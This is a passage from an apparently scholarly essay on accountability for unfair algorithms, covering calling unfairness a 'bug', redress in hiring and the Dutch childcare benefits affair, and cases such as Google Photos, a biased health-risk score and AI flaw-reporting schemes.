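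If Birch gives the same explanation every year and the panel accepts it every year, one could fairly object that Birch is simply paying for permission to discriminate. Bovens's definition requires that someone can judge the employer, but not that the judgement be strict or that conduct improve. The panel also needs some independence. Bovens accepts that an actor may take on an obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit, but if Birch's own recruiters decide the appeals and can abolish them at any time, it's hard to see who the forum is.

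### Which 20 people?

To compensate the 20 or so qualified people from B who missed the shortlist because of the disparity, Birch has to know who they are.

Birch can't know which qualified applicants from group B were rejected because the old screen had a higher error rate for B than for A. The screen rejected 80 qualified people from B, and 60 of them would have been rejected even at A's rate. Nothing in the records separates those 60 from the other 20. Birch could run the old applications through a corrected screen, but another corrected screen with the same error rates might pick different people. Birch doesn't even know which 80 of the 175 rejected applicants from B were qualified.

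Cooper and colleagues describe the general difficulty. A higher error rate exposes a whole group to more risk, but the harm falls on particular people, so it is unclear whether the actor should answer to the group or only to the people harmed. Suppose a place on the shortlist is worth $1,000 to a qualified applicant. The disparity then cost group B's qualified applicants $20,000 in total, and Birch might divide the money in several ways:

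| Whom Birch pays | Each person receives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 qualified people it turned down, in full | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| The same 80 people, for a one-in-four chance of being among the 20 | $250 | $20,000 |
| All 175 people it turned down from B, in equal shares | $114 | $20,000 |

Paying all 80 in full compensates 60 people for a loss they didn't suffer. Paying them $250 each makes the total correct, but no one receives the right amount. Either way, Birch must first identify the 80, perhaps by testing everyone it turned down. Splitting the money equally among all 175 avoids that step, but more than half of it goes to unqualified people.

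An explanation is much easier to distribute than money. Every qualified applicant from B faced the higher risk, so Birch can tell all 200 applicants from B what happened without working out who was qualified. The answer to "To whom?" may therefore differ between the explanation and the money.

### Four remedies

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI systems. Recourse halts the harm. Repair corrects it, to put the harmed party back where they were. Reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Alder's correction is recourse, and it helps with prevention, but it gives nothing to the people the old screen turned down. Birch's payments are reparation. A successful appeal is repair if the job is still open.

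Engineers, however, usually use "repair" to mean fixing the software. Hopkins and colleagues use the word in both senses. In their main example, a company updates a program that transcribes doctors' notes. The new version is better overall but makes more mistakes with some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. Another company's model uses the notes to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its estimates get worse in some hospitals. Doctors then respond more slowly to high-risk patients. Hopkins and colleagues count a further update to the transcription program as repair, although it would not help a patient whom doctors had already treated too late.

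Hopkins and colleagues think redress must be achievable, and the parties who would have to act must either agree to it or have no choice. In the hospital case, the sepsis company may not know that the transcription company exists. In the hiring case, Birch might be unable to reopen a job that someone else now holds, or it might be able to and refuse. A forum with real powers could overcome Birch's refusal but couldn't create a vacancy. Hopkins and colleagues also argue that someone must recognise a harm before any redress is possible. Alder's rejected applicants haven't got that far, because they don't know that the screen was unfair to them.

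### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a machine learning system to score applications for risk, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also searched by nationality when they suspected organised fraud.

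The authority, not the model, decided what happened to parents after that. Under its all-or-nothing reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs could lose a whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. In one operation, officials stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Removing nationality from the model might have spared some foreign parents an investigation, but a Dutch parent with a missing receipt could still have faced financial ruin.

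The officials who reviewed high-risk applications couldn't see why the model had scored those applications highly, so they couldn't have explained the scores to parents. Parents did have several forums to turn to. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation, which he had no power to order. Parents could also go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. This case is awkward for Bovens's definition because the parents had a forum that could question and overrule the authority, but for years it sided with the authority.

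A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month, although the same prime minister led the next one. Bovens would call this hierarchical accountability, since those at the top answered for everyone below them. But the resignation doesn't establish who put nationality into the model, or why. The Dutch Data Protection Authority did investigate the use of nationality and found it unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. Bovens had noted years earlier that Dutch law shields the organs of the central state from criminal liability.

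The state then faced Birch's problem when it had to decide whom to compensate. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The ministry replied that it could not reliably determine the number without reassessing every file, and the government has no plans to ask for the money back.

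Some parents are still waiting for compensation. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of it, was a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017, when she warned in an internal memo that the authority was treating parents unlawfully. In September 2026 she told parliament that one foundation was settling about 300 claims for additional compensation a month. It would have to settle at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to an offer to get one by the end of 2027, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

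Money is the wrong remedy for families whose children the authorities took into care. The government promised to review all these children's files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it will not do so for now. The programme interviewed a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family.

Other children have gone to court themselves. On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, three members of parliament sent the government written questions about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

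## How calling something a bug can excuse people

Long before anyone applied the word "bug" to unfairness, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, asked his colleagues to say "error" instead. He thought "bug" was dishonest because it makes the programmer's own mistake sound like a creature that crept into the program while the programmer wasn't looking. He also expected the change to raise standards, because people think of a program with one bug as almost correct when it is in fact wrong.

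Gotterbarn similarly complained in 2001 that because programmers talk about "finding" bugs, they concentrate on locating the flaw and pay less attention to how it got into the program or how to keep similar flaws out of the next one. Suppose the developer of the hiring screen replaces the managers' ratings with work samples and closes the bug report. If nobody asks who accepted the ratings, or why, the employer may use the same ratings next year to train a program that recommends promotions.

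Neither Dijkstra nor Gotterbarn tested whether the word "bug" helps excuse people. A programmer who says "that's my bug" is accepting blame. And Gotterbarn's list of excuses includes "computer error", which uses Dijkstra's preferred word, "error", but doesn't mention the programmer. He also lists the excuses that the client failed to specify what it needed, that nobody can prove a program free of errors, and that complex systems are bound to fail sometimes. A developer can claim that a failure was unavoidable whatever word she uses for it, and "bug" works as an excuse mainly when people believe that claim.

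### The argument from inevitability

Helen Nissenbaum criticised this kind of excuse in 1996 and returned to it in 2022 as one of Cooper and colleagues. She used "bug" broadly, for mistakes in modelling and design as well as in code. The reasoning she attacked has three premises:

1. Bugs are inevitable in any substantial program.
2. Nobody is at fault for what is inevitable.
3. If nobody is at fault for a harm, nobody has to answer for it.

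If all three are true, nobody has to answer for the harm a bug causes. People then accept the harm, in Nissenbaum's words, as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

Most engineers accept some version of the first premise, and so does Nissenbaum. Dijkstra would have rejected it. He wanted programmers to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and he designed an introductory course in which students could not run their programs. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification is right, and in the hiring example the mistake was in the specification.

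The argument fails at its second premise. Even if a program is bound to have some bugs, it doesn't follow that this particular bug was inevitable. Gotterbarn describes a major telephone outage in the United States in 1991. Engineers had changed three lines in a signalling program of several million lines and didn't test the change because they thought it was too small to matter. The change introduced the error that caused the outage. They could have tested those three lines, even though nobody could have removed every fault from a program that size.

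The excuse that bugs are inevitable can be weak. Suppose a program has 100 bugs at release, careful testing would have removed 90 of them, and each bug is equally likely to hurt someone. Some bugs were inevitable, but if one hurts you, there is a 90% chance that careful testing would have removed it.

The number of unavoidable bugs also changes. Cooper and colleagues point out that new debugging tools and stricter norms can turn an "inevitable" bug into a sign of sloppy work. If a new tool would catch five of the remaining ten, a developer who doesn't use it now has 95 avoidable bugs. A developer who had never heard of comparing false negative rates between groups might once have had a fair excuse for missing the gap in the hiring screen, but that excuse is much weaker now that researchers have published methods for making the comparison.

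According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum thinks people excuse bugs partly because computing has no clear standards of negligence. Without them, it is hard to tell a careless mistake from one that a careful programmer could also have made. She advises presuming that someone is responsible until a careful inquiry finds that nobody was at fault. John Ladd goes further and would assume that someone is responsible, however hard it is to find out who. Nissenbaum's version seems fairer, since it accepts that nobody may be at fault for bugs that careful testing would have missed. It also gives developers, who have the records, a reason to investigate.

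One can also reject the third premise, because someone may owe an explanation without being at fault. This reply is harder to make under Nissenbaum's 1996 account, which followed Feinberg in describing people as accountable when they answer for harms that are their fault. She therefore had to show that "inevitable" bugs often are somebody's fault.

### Many hands, the computer, and the owner

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability, and each of them makes "it was a bug" easier to accept.

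She called one of them "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person who made the mistake is often not the one whose action directly caused the harm. In the hiring example, the developer chose the label, but a recruiter sent the rejection. Gotterbarn mentions the Therac-25, a radiation machine involved in several deaths. Nancy Leveson, who wrote about its technical failures, concluded that too many people had contributed for anyone to assign responsibility. Nissenbaum objected that if we stop looking for who is responsible in complex cases, we accept "agentless mishaps". An investigation can still lead to reforms without identifying a single culprit. After the accidents, US regulators changed their reporting rules for radiation equipment, according to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped.

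Another barrier to accountability is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which caused the injury but had no intent. People are more tempted to blame a computer than a bullet because the computer has taken over work that a person used to be responsible for, such as choosing whom to interview.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies cite trade secrets when refusing to let independent auditors examine their systems. The developer of the hiring screen could call the gap an unfortunate bug, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had known for a year.

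### Errors that everyone expects

Nissenbaum was writing mostly about programs with hand-written rules. Cooper and colleagues think the excuse has become more plausible since then. A learning system makes statistical predictions, so people expect some of them to be wrong, and many experts would call such errors features of machine learning rather than bugs. But the excuse is better for some kinds of failure than for others.

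The problem with calling something a bug is worst when the fault is in a modelling premise. Before training starts, somebody decides what kind of pattern the model can represent and what its labels mean. A developer who picks a straight-line model rules out every curved pattern. Some researchers have assumed that physical characteristics reveal whether a person is a criminal or what their sexual orientation is. Because that assumption is false, their models support no sound conclusion, even if they do better than chance. People choose premises like these, just as someone chose to use managers' ratings in the hiring screen.

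Individual errors are harder to avoid. Developers distrust a model that gets every answer right, because it has probably memorised its training data and will do badly on new cases. So no developer can honestly promise that a hiring screen will never reject a qualified person. This is a reason not to blame the developer merely because errors occur, but it doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable or how the employer should treat the people affected.

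A model can also perform worse in use than it did in testing. Suppose the hiring screen shortlisted 40% of the qualified people in group A during testing but only 25% a year later. The job may have changed, the test records may never have resembled the real applicants, or nobody may have been monitoring the results. The developer might call the decline a bug in any of these cases, even those where someone was careless.

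Developers can also use randomness as an excuse. Many training procedures shuffle the records, and a different order can produce a different model. Cooper and colleagues cite work by Forde and colleagues in which changing only the order made a tumour detector's performance vary surprisingly widely. A developer could therefore blame a missed tumour on chance.

But developers can measure this kind of chance. Suppose the developer trains the hiring screen 20 times, shuffling the records differently each time, and the false negative rate for group B ranges from 65% to 80%. If the developer then releases the version with the 80% rate because it has slightly better precision, that rate results from the developer's choice as well as from chance. A developer who trains the screen only once doesn't know whether 80% is typical, but could have found out by training it more times.

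### Ninety-four per cent accurate

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that checks images for skin cancer. The engineers show that it is 94% accurate, and it is just as accurate in use, so it gives about 60 wrong answers among 1,000 patients.

If a diagnostic program misses a woman's tumour and she asks why, the engineers can tell her there was a bug. If she replies that the program was wrong about 59 other people too, they can say that it is 94% accurate, as specified. If she objects that an average doesn't explain what happened to her, they can go back to calling her case a bug. Cooper and colleagues describe this switching between excuses in a footnote, which may be the most useful part of their analysis because each excuse sounds reasonable on its own.

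The two excuses contradict each other if the engineers have only one requirement. If they required 94% accuracy overall, missing her tumour doesn't violate that requirement, so it isn't a bug. If they required the program to find every tumour, her case is a bug, but the program isn't performing as specified. They could consistently have two requirements, such as 94% accuracy overall and no missed tumours above a certain size. But they would have to state both before she complained, and then anyone could check which one her case violated.

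"As specified" also leaves open whether the specification was any good. If 6% of the patients have a tumour, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is 94% accurate and finds no tumours at all. An overall figure can also hide a large difference between groups:

| Patients | Number | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 36 | 96% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 24 | 76% |
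| All | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |

Somebody decided to measure overall accuracy and to accept 60 errors per 1,000 patients. Cooper and colleagues warn that people come to treat such an error rate as a fixed property of the system, even though it results from human decisions.

The 94% figure at least limits how much the engineers can blame on bad luck. If the errors are independent, there will usually be between about 45 and 75 per 1,000 patients. If a hospital counts 120, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the engineers have to look for another, such as patients who differ from those in the training data.

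Gotterbarn gives a real example of a system built "as specified". A defence contractor had to build a shoulder-held missile launcher that could destroy attack helicopters at 1,000 yards with 97% efficiency. The launcher exceeded this requirement, but a software error sometimes made it overheat, and the burns killed the person who fired it. When the government refused to make the final payment, the company sued, arguing that the system was "in full compliance with the specifications". The specification apparently didn't include a requirement that the launcher not kill its user, because nobody thought it was necessary to write one.

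The developer of the hiring screen can use both excuses. Suppose a qualified woman from group B complains about her rejection. The developer can say that every screen misses some good people and that her case was a bug. If she then discovers that the screen rejected 80 of the 100 qualified people in her group, the developer can reply that 80% of the shortlist was qualified and the contract required only 75%.

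She could hold the developer to either answer. If her rejection was a bug, the developer should find the flaw and look for other people it affected. If the screen worked as specified, the developer and the employer should explain why they specified precision and said nothing about false negatives. By switching between the two answers, the developer avoids both the investigation and the explanation.

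Cooper and colleagues note that Northpointe defended COMPAS by blaming its unequal error rates on the mathematical conflict between fairness measures, rather than calling them a mistake.

### Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what it recognises in them. The next month Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas", and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, asked for permission to look at the data in Alciné's account to find out what had happened, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes other replies in which Zunger called the result "100% Not OK" and "high on my list of bugs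 you never want to see happen". A spokeswoman said Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

Zunger accepted the complaint at once and thanked Alciné for reporting it, so he wasn't using "bug" to dodge it. He made a weaker point when he said, as quoted in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. That comparison makes the "gorillas" label look like an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't show that the app made such mistakes equally often for every race. Even equal rates wouldn't make the harm equal, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries.

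Google's first fix didn't work, so it stopped using the label and promised longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. It found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. The app could still find baboons and orangutans. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that it could no longer find those either, so the block seems to have grown.

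This fix fully meets a requirement that the app never label a person as a gorilla. Margaret Mitchell, who later worked with the Photos team as a researcher at Google, supported it, at least for a while. She argued that people rarely need to search for gorillas and that, with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone. She accepts that some errors are inevitable, but concludes that a company that can't prevent a harmful error can stop offering the feature, which is the opposite of the conclusion Nissenbaum criticised.

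The block also makes it hard to tell whether Google fixed the underlying problem. A spokesman told the newspaper that the company had made its image collections more diverse, but users can't test the result by searching for apes. One effort to collect more diverse data also caused harm. In 2019 Google hired contractors to scan more faces of people with dark skin for a feature on Android phones, and the contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

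Alciné had replied to Google in 2015, "I understand HOW this happens; the problem is moreso on the WHY." Only 2% of Google's employees were Black, and the journalist Charles Pulliam-Moore suggested that hiring more engineers of colour would make such failures rarer. Eight years later, two former employees who had worked on the technology gave the most specific explanation. They told The New York Times that Google had trained it on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release.

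The public learned why Google's 2015 test fell short from former employees who talked to a newspaper. By their account, the failure was avoidable, and a later episode supports them. During internal tests of its Nest home-security camera, Google found that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed the problem before customers could use the product. Google could catch this kind of error when it looked for it. But the former employees' explanation doesn't identify who decided that the 2015 testing was sufficient.

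AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a later failure, in 2020, when a Google image service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". Google told AlgorithmWatch that the work of fighting unfair bias "is never complete". That is probably true, but it would be just as true of a company that hadn't tested carefully.

### "Bugs, not features"

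In early 2023, users were complaining that ChatGPT gave politically biased answers. OpenAI replied with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which explained how the company trained the system. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. Human reviewers then rated sample answers, following guidelines not to favour any political group. OpenAI wrote that any biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features".

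The statement is mainly a denial of intent. It doesn't show that the biases were a surprise, since the same post acknowledges that models pick up biases from the text they learn from. Calling bias a bug lets a company say it was unintended, but calling it a feature of machine learning would also have offered an excuse, because the company could then say it was unavoidable.

Besides calling bias a bug, OpenAI published part of its guidelines and promised reviewers clearer instructions about bias. It also said it was working on releasing aggregate information about who the reviewers were and exploring audits by outside organisations. The company gave the explanation itself and wrote that technology companies "must be accountable for producing policies that stand up to scrutiny". But a company's product can be biased even if its policy is impartial. OpenAI also thanked users for their vigilance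 in holding it accountable, but users who complained had no power to make the company answer to them, which accountability would require under Bovens's definition.

Two years later, in 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. This gave the company a more detailed requirement to judge its models against. Joanne Jang, who led product work on model behaviour, told Fox News that when "there are bugs in the behavior", meaning outputs that don't match the document, the public can know that the company is working on them. For example, a model asked whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder should give the advantages and drawbacks of both, so a moralising answer in favour of adoption would be a bug. OpenAI also began using a set of difficult prompts to measure how well its models followed each principle. *Inside our approach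 to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the document as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior".

This is better than calling something a bug without saying what it departs from, because outsiders can read the requirement and point to violations. But OpenAI writes the requirement and can revise it. Jang also said that language models are rarely deterministic, meaning the same question can get different answers, and that correcting them is "an ongoing area of science". Both statements are reasonable, but together they could excuse almost any single answer. A user who suspects a bias can account for the variation by asking the same question 100 times and counting the slanted answers. Jang's second statement gives no deadline, so it would help to know how many slanted answers OpenAI considers too many.

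More recently, in August 2026, users accused Google's chatbot Gemini of bias over race and nationality. The title of Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) indicates what they objected to. The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) similarly describes AI assistants that offered safety tips after a user mentioned being with someone Algerian or Lebanese. Patrick Charlier, director of Belgium's equality body Unia, had said that artificial intelligence can be racist. Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist in Brussels, disagreed, arguing that it has no feelings or intentions.

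Bersini is right that a chatbot can't be guilty of prejudice, for the same reason that Nissenbaum's bullet can't be guilty of murder. A company could use that point alone as an excuse, but Bersini also said that AI reflects people, through the data they produce and the algorithms they write. Those people may not have intended the safety tips either. But a developer can test for them before release, as Themis would, by changing only the companion's nationality, and someone at the company can say whether anybody ran that test.

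## How treating unfairness as a defect can create duties

A tester who files a bug report on a payroll program is telling the developers that the program is wrong, that they can correct it, and that one of them has to. So when a company calls an unfair result a bug, its critics can hold it to a duty to fix that result, even if the company only meant that the result was an accident.

Cooper and colleagues describe how calling a problem a "bug" can serve as an excuse, but they think fairness researchers mostly declined to use it. Those researchers could have set a tolerable amount of unfairness and built models that stayed within it. Developers would then have answered complaints by pointing to the limit, like the engineers with their 94% accurate cancer program. Instead, researchers more often blamed biased or unbalanced training data and looked for ways to cope with it.

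People in the field came to expect developers to look for unfairness and correct it. "The data was biased" could easily have become another excuse instead, since the history behind the data is also hard to avoid. Cooper and colleagues hope that researchers will treat other harms, such as privacy violations, as they treat unfairness.

The complaint that this work neglected accountability still holds, because the new expectations mostly let professional peers criticise a developer's methods. Peers are one of Bovens's five kinds of accountability forum, but applicants rejected by a biased screening tool still have no standing to question the developer.

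### People who deny that there is a bug

People can hold a company responsible for a bug only if they agree that the bug exists, and Dan Luu observes in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* that they often don't. An Asian student at MIT asked an image tool called Playground AI to turn her photo into a professional one for LinkedIn, and it gave her a white face with blue eyes. Some commenters replied that most professional stock photos show white people, so the result was to be expected. The company's chief executive asked whether rolling a 1 once would show that a die was biased.

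Luu imagines booking a tyre change through a garage's chatbot and finding that the garage has changed the oil instead, because oil changes are the most common appointment. Everyone would call that a bug, even after hearing the explanation. He allows that a bug in a learning system may be too hard to fix, but that is different from claiming that the software is behaving correctly.

Repeating the test can answer the question about the die. Luu, who is of Vietnamese descent, ran his own photo through the tool and shows four results. Three look European and the fourth is ambiguous. If the tool changed only one face in ten, and he didn't pick out the worst cases, the chance of four changed faces would be 1 in 10,000.

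He also looked at three online discussions of autocorrect errors, where only 2 of 255 comments denied that the errors were bugs. In discussions of image tools and chatbots, he often finds that about half the commenters deny it. The count is informal, and people argue about race more than about spelling. Still, a company that denies the bug is rejecting the requirement itself, so getting it to say "that's a bug" can be progress for the person complaining.

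### Correcting software and correcting people

Some economists and lawyers argue that unfairness is easier to find and correct in software than in people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, start from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why she preferred one candidate. An investigator can't rerun her decision with a different name on the CV, but can do this with an algorithm.

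Kleinberg and colleagues think investigators don't need to read an algorithm's code, which won't reveal what the algorithm will do. They distinguish the "screener", which scores the applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from data. For the trainer, people have to choose which outcome to predict, which information to use and which past cases to learn from. An investigator with a record of those choices can test whether a gap comes from one of them or from something outside the process, such as worse schools. In the hiring example, the record would show that the developer chose managers' ratings as the label, whereas a manager who marks group B lower would be unlikely to write that down.

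This can also change what counts as a good repair. Kleinberg and colleagues describe teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm given each student's race can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. Discrimination law, however, often tries to prevent such uses of race. The repair depends on grades being a more reliable label than the letters. In the hiring screen, the slanted ratings are the label, so giving the screen data on who belongs to group B would not help.

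Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he worked on. For the first, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months sending fictitious résumés to employers and setting up telephone numbers for the replies. A white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%, but this was an average, so it didn't show that any particular firm was at fault. Training people about their implicit biases also seems to have a modest effect at best. In the second study, finding the bias in a health algorithm was a statistical exercise, and his team soon had a prototype of a fix.

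If this is right, developers have less excuse for leaving unfairness uncorrected. An employer can probably change a label by next month, though it may not be able to change its managers' attitudes that quickly. But the argument depends heavily on access to the algorithm and its data. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store the training data and everything else that goes into an algorithm, and to make it all available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote that the proper regulation did not yet exist.

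The contrast between algorithms and people may also be narrower than it looks. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparities that works for both. It would flag an employer who favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the employer's intent. Human unfairness can therefore be measured, though it remains difficult to correct.

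### A health score that predicted cost

The health algorithm is the best-known case of researchers finding unfairness, explaining it and getting the maker to work on a fix. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

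In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

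The researchers then simulated a score without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm, which did not use race, was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients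 were, so the software could meet a requirement to predict cost while failing a requirement to find the sickest patients.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one scored highest:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
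|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new label made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so a health system that mainly wants to save money has a reason to keep the old one. Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

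Obermeyer and colleagues first contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put an improved version into a later release, and the researchers worked on it without pay. Mullainathan says his team also offered health systems free help with building a fairer algorithm, and many accepted.

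None of this required anyone to be at fault, and Mullainathan concluded that the manufacturer never intended a biased result. On 25 October 2019, just as the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its product Impact Pro. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* describes the letter as the first step in an investigation.

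So a technical finding about a label gave regulators grounds to demand an answer. They didn't have to prove what anyone at the company intended, and the study had already shown that a better label was feasible. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that in July 2024 one of the two departments behind the letter told insurers they would be responsible for biased pricing and underwriting by outside tools, and must look for less biased alternatives.

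### Reports from outside

Obermeyer and colleagues had an unusual amount of data. Most people who suspect unfairness have much less, and they need somewhere to report their suspicion.

In 2020 Twitter users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured people with light skin. The software predicted which point in a picture would attract the most attention and centred the preview there. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), by researchers at the company, confirmed systematic disparities. One cause was that the software used only the highest-scoring point, so if one face scored 51 and another 50, the first got the whole preview. The researchers recommended giving users more control over how their pictures appeared, and Twitter began showing photos uncropped.

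That summer Twitter also published the cropping code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms in it. Twitter called the contest a bias bounty, after the "bug bounties" that security teams have long run. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that making a face look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned tended to raise the score the code gave it. But the company chose the software, the rules and the judges. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off most of the team behind the contest.

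Security researchers have a stronger system for reporting defects, developed over about 30 years. Someone who finds a weakness in a company's software tells the company first, gives it enough time to fix the problem, and then tells the public. If the company ignores the report, the finder will probably publish the weakness anyway. MITRE manages a public catalogue that gives each weakness a number, and it also handles disputes.

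A biased hiring screen doesn't fit in a catalogue of weaknesses that somebody could exploit. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposes a parallel system for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state the intent and scope in an extended "model card", a public document that describes what a model is for. An independent panel would settle disputes.

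Developers write the cards, so they can affect what counts as a flaw. The gap in the hiring screen is a flaw if the developer promises in the card to find qualified people in every group, but it may not be one if the developer promises only to predict managers' ratings. Cattell and colleagues partly address this problem by letting the scope grow to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee.

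They also point out that a company may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check. Suppose ten qualified applicants from group B compare results and find that the screen rejected eight of them. Even at group A's rejection rate of 60%, eight or more rejections out of ten would happen about one time in six, so the employer could reasonably attribute them to chance. If an outsider could see the results for all 100 qualified applicants from B and count 80 rejections, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. The right to report is therefore of little use without access to records or a way to combine many people's reports.

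Finding the right recipient for a report is another obstacle. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. They conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" the reporting of weaknesses in ordinary software. They built a single form, with six required fields, that can be sent to many developers, agencies and databases at once.

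These arrangements differ most in what happens after a report:

| | Who may report | Who should reply | If there is no reply, or no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security disclosure | Anyone who finds a weakness | The company that makes the software | The finder can publish, and MITRE handles disputes about the catalogue |
| Cattell and colleagues' proposal | Users and outside researchers | The model's developer | An independent panel settles disputes |
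| FLARE-AI | Anyone | The recipients the reporter chooses | Nothing compels a reply, but several organisations may have the report |

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral body give each confirmed AI hazard a public number, after the reporter and the model's provider have analysed the problem together. A number would make a flaw harder to forget, but someone other than the provider needs the power to confirm the flaw. Otherwise, an uncooperative provider could prevent its flaws from being listed.

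### Fairness debt

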